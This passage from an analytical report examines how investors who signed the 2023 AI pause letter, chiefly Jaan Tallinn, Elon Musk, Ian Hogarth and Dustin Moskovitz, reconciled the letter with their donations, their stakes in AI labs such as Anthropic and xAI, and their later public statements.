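Musk's best-known gift to AI safety came in January 2015, eight years before the letter, when he gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That summer FLI announced grants totaling about $7 million to 37 projects, funded partly by another donor. Musk's gift supported research rather than efforts to slow AI development, and it helped turn AI safety into a field that academics could get paid to work in.

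Musk also helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and supported it in its early years, giving less than $45 million in total, according to OpenAI. Whether this counts as giving to AI safety depends on how one sees OpenAI. Musk said he wanted a counterweight to Google that would share its work for the public good, but the organisation aimed from the start to build very capable AI and went on to make GPT-4.

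It is unclear whether Musk has given anything to AI safety since March 2023. The Musk Foundation must list its grants in its annual tax returns, but gifts he makes in his own name would not appear there. His largest recent promise is unrelated to AI safety. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) reports that he promised $10 billion in shares for children in the United States.

Godula described himself as a "previous" FLI donor, so he had given at least once before the letter. The size and date of the gift are not known, and it may not have been for AI, because FLI also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

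It has not been established whether Hogarth, Huber, Heijnen or Mostaque donated to AI safety. Private donors seldom have to disclose what they give, and American charities can usually keep their donors' names out of their public tax returns. A donation by Hogarth would not normally appear in the government's register of his interests either.

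## How they explained themselves, and the replies

Tallinn has defended his investments in more detail than any other investor on the list, and his defence has changed. At first he hoped that his money would make AI companies more careful. Later he argued that the profits would pay for safety work, which could be true even if an investor had no influence on the company.

### Tallinn's first plan

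By April 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor. He told the outlet that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that companies building a dangerous technology would have some shareholders who worried about it. He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He liked the idea of a lab focused on safety, but he called its creation "proliferation", since another competitor might make everyone move faster.

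Investing in Anthropic to displace less careful investors need not reduce the total going into AI, because an investor who loses a place in the funding round can put the money into a rival. The plan therefore helps only if the more careful shareholder changes what the company does. Tallinn had turned down a board seat, so he could influence the company only by persuasion.

Five weeks after the pause letter, he said that "Plan A failed". He complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, while it worked on safety. But he doubted that Anthropic or anyone else should be building such systems. He now thought the best thing governments could do was to cap the computing power used to train a new model. Such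 a cap would have applied to Anthropic too, and could have reduced the value of his own shares.

### His later defence

In 2025 Tallinn answered critics on LessWrong, where he described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing to invest would not stop them. He also argued that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs that giving most if AI advances quickly.

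Together, these claims present AI shares as a kind of insurance. The shares may disappoint if AI advances slowly, but then there is more time to make it safe. If AI advances fast, the shares rise sharply and the gains pay for a larger response. The argument holds only if Anthropic doesn't need his money, the investment does no other harm, and he can sell in time.

### Would Anthropic have raised the money anyway?

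Tallinn's critic on LessWrong argued that Anthropic would have had a harder start without support from Tallinn and Moskovitz. In the critic's view, people worried about AI could have agreed not to help launch another company of this kind, and Anthropic might then have lost much of its early base. The critic admitted that refusing to help would also have alienated the founders, and that the community would have lost its influence over them.

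Tallinn replied that the founders would have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. The critic largely agreed that investors were already keen enough in the year before ChatGPT to supply a few hundred million dollars. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares about a year after the Series A, so large sums were available. But FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, belonged to the same circle of donors worried about AI, so the purchase is poor evidence of what ordinary venture firms would have done.

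Tallinn was less sure about recruitment. He thought it plausible that Anthropic's ability to point to "aligned" investors, who shared its concern for safety, had helped it hire its first staff. He also believed that the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If he is right, Anthropic could easily have raised the same cash elsewhere, but would have had more trouble finding investors who offered the same freedom and reputation. Those advantages could have made Anthropic more careful, but also a stronger competitor. His claim about how much the company would have raised without him is probably correct, but it doesn't cover everything he contributed.

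The claim that "someone else would have done it" is also hard to reconcile with the pause letter, because a lab could use the same argument to refuse to pause. FLI hoped to overcome that reasoning and get the labs to act together, and the critic wanted investors to act together too.

### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and its views on safety, or to take part personally in work that he believed increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares might bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour. These reasons would apply even if Anthropic could raise the money elsewhere.

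Tallinn conceded much of this. He too had hesitated over the danger of signalling approval, and he discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI around the time of the investment. But a world in which he had declined to invest did not look obviously better to him. He added that the difference might still become apparent.

He has publicly criticised frontier labs, including Anthropic, and signed a letter asking them to pause, so owning Anthropic shares has not kept him silent. It is harder to rule out that the shares influenced his opinion of the company. Anthropic may really have been the most careful lab in 2023, but a shareholder would also have a reason to want to believe that.

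As a partial remedy, the critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns before investing in any company he feared might do more harm than good. Engineers thinking of joining would then know what to watch for, and outsiders could hold the executives to account. Tallinn answered that he almost never had such fears about companies outside AI, but he did not say whether he would publish them for AI companies.

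He also conceded that his critics had a point under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. One worried investor may make no difference to Anthropic's funding, but if all worried investors invest for that reason, together they may supply much of it.

Wei Dai did not want this support. His best guess was that two people's decisions are too weakly linked for the theory to matter, since people differ in their attitudes to risk, ethics and trust in others. Tallinn thought he and Dai were similar enough for the comparison to hold. Dai's refusal rests on ordinary reasons, which hold whether he or Tallinn is right about the theory.

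### Shares he could not sell

Another LessWrong user asked Tallinn whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic yet, and whether he expected to before advanced AI arrived. Tallinn did not mention any profit in his reply, but he agreed that illiquidity, the difficulty of selling private shares, was "a big constraint" on his giving, and that his policy "does not work too well" if AI arrives very soon.

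This is a serious concession, because he had said his money would matter most if AI advanced quickly. The investments he held as insurance would gain value on paper, but the cash might come too late to train researchers or pass laws.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has removed much of the difficulty. Stanciuc puts the money raised at $107.3 billion, including a private placement, so the stock has buyers, although early holders may have agreed not to sell for some months. But the listing came more than five years after Tallinn invested, and until then he could do little with the stake to help the organisations he wanted to support unless he found a private buyer or borrowed against it.

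### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An investor puts $10 million into an AI lab, later makes a profit of $1 billion, and gives part of that profit to safety work. Some of the $10 million replaced money the lab would have raised elsewhere, and only the rest added to the lab's funding. Each dollar of that added funding does harm that takes $50 of safety grants to undo.

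| Share the lab would have raised anyway | Extra money for the lab | Grants needed to undo the harm | Share of profit given away | Grants made | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.5 million | $25 million | 1% | $10 million | −$15 million |
| 95% | $0.5 million | $25 million | 10% | $100 million | +$75 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $250 million | 10% | $100 million | −$150 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $250 million | 50% | $500 million | +$250 million |

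Whether giving away 10 per cent of the profit makes the investment good depends on how much of the money the lab would have raised anyway. If it would have raised 95 per cent, the investor breaks even by giving away 2.5 per cent of the profit. If it would have raised only half, the investor has to give away 25 per cent.

The $50 is the weakest number, since nobody knows how much safety work it takes to offset a dollar of early funding. At $500, an investor who supplied $5 million of extra money would do net harm even after giving away the whole profit. The calculation also assumes that the grants work and arrive in time, and it leaves out Wei Dai's worries about approval and bias.

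Tallinn's defence is strongest if Anthropic did not need him and he gives away a large part of the gain, which he can still choose to do.

### Musk's reasons

Musk never seemed to have much faith in the pause. Fortune (2023) reported in June that he had not thought anyone would agree to it. On 12 July, the day he announced xAI, he told two members of Congress that he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego. Two days later he said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. Fortune (2023) described his approach as taking an active role in the technology to keep it from becoming dangerous.

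Musk's account in July is hard to reconcile with xAI's registration date, but the remark reported in June suggests a possible explanation. If he never expected a pause, he could have wanted one while starting a lab. On that reading, his signature expressed a wish and did not require him to give anything up.

In counterclaims filed against Musk in April 2025, OpenAI alleged that he "quietly created" xAI and days later backed the call for a pause. It claimed his aim was "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up", in a passage quoted in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to 'take down' AI rival*.

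The dates are consistent with this charge but don't prove it, and OpenAI, as Musk's opponent in court, had a strong incentive to interpret his motives in the worst way. If Musk doubted that anyone would agree to pause, he could hardly have relied on the letter to hold OpenAI back. He may still have thought it worth trying, since signing took little effort.

Musk had to answer some of these points under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. They write that he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada registration shows that he incorporated it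 first.

Musk's answer describes the letter accurately but does not explain why he didn't say that he had just founded a competitor to the company with the most to lose from a pause. Readers who saw his name near the top of the list of signatories would have wanted to know that.

Musk also testified that the people building artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's, should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns" (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). But he acknowledged that xAI exists to make a profit. When Savitt asked whether the profit motive was a danger there too, Musk agreed that it was a problem across the industry (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, under "Some Safety Risk").

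Savitt also asked why Musk had never formed a nonprofit to build general AI, if nonprofit ownership mattered so much. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk said, and asked why he would create another one. Piedmont Exedra considered this his best moment under cross-examination. His answer fairly addresses the suggestion that he never tried, but it doesn't explain why he made xAI a commercial company.

Savitt argued more broadly that Musk worried about safety mainly when other people were in charge. He had some support from a 2016 email in which Musk told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. In court, Musk said he had only been speculating. He also confirmed that an early plan for a commercial OpenAI would have given him sole control at first, although he expected to lose it as other investors joined.

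The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made a similar point while the jury was out of the room. When Musk's lawyer pressed to let an expert witness discuss human extinction, she refused and said it was "ironic that your client is developing the same technology".

The verdict did not settle what Musk intended in 2023. The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and he said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). His fear of AI may well be real, since he talked about it years before he owned an AI company. But he has not explained why that fear called for a pause by his competitors and then, once they refused, a fast expansion by xAI.

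### Hogarth's reasons

In April 2023, within weeks of signing, Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times called *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. The essay is stronger evidence of his views than his entry far down the signatory list, because in it he argued at length for slowing down.

Ian Hogarth took the government post two months later, and his public explanation was mostly about money. On 18 June he wrote on Twitter that AI safety had been "significantly under-resourced" even as funding for companies pursuing general AI passed $20 billion in total. He praised Britain for making a remarkable commitment to the field, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?*. The taskforce started with £100 million, less than 1 per cent of the sum he gave for the companies.

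He was concerned about AI safety before the letter. The 2022 edition of his annual State of AI Report cited a survey in which 69 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted more work on safety. It also predicted that organisations working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would attract more than $100 million in 2023.

The government wanted the taskforce to assess the risks of advanced models and prepare for an international summit, but it also wanted Britain to lead in using the technology. Some companies had agreed to give the taskforce early access to their models. Hogarth could help build the outside scrutiny that FLI had asked for, but his post gave him no power to stop a training run.

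### Later statements

The investors could repeat or sharpen their position by signing three later statements. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so signing was compatible with building frontier models. Tallinn signed too, but this adds little to his record because the statement asked for less than the pause letter he had already signed.

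The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute goes further than the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would have no fixed end date, lasting until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute counts 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter drew.

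A third statement, in November 2026, called Anthropic unsafe. Signing it would have meant Tallinn publicly criticising a company in which he held most of his fortune, so his signature would have been stronger evidence than his signature on either of the others.

It is unconfirmed whether Tallinn signed either of the two later statements, or whether the other six investors signed any of the three. These gaps don't count for or against them.

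### Moskovitz's transfer

Moskovitz is not known to have signed the pause letter. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, handled their Anthropic stake differently, moving it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman gave this explanation in a New York Times report, reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), but declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

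The transfer partly addresses Wei Dai's worry about bias, because the couple's own fortune no longer rises with Anthropic's share price. But the nonprofit's assets do, so anyone who hopes to spend them on good causes still has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The transfer also doesn't undo any approval or recruiting help the original investment gave the company.

Tallinn says he will spend the proceeds on AI safety, but he can still decide how much to give and when. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up that choice by transferring shares to a nonprofit almost two years before the listing, when nobody knew what the shares would sell for. The nonprofit is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check what it does with them.
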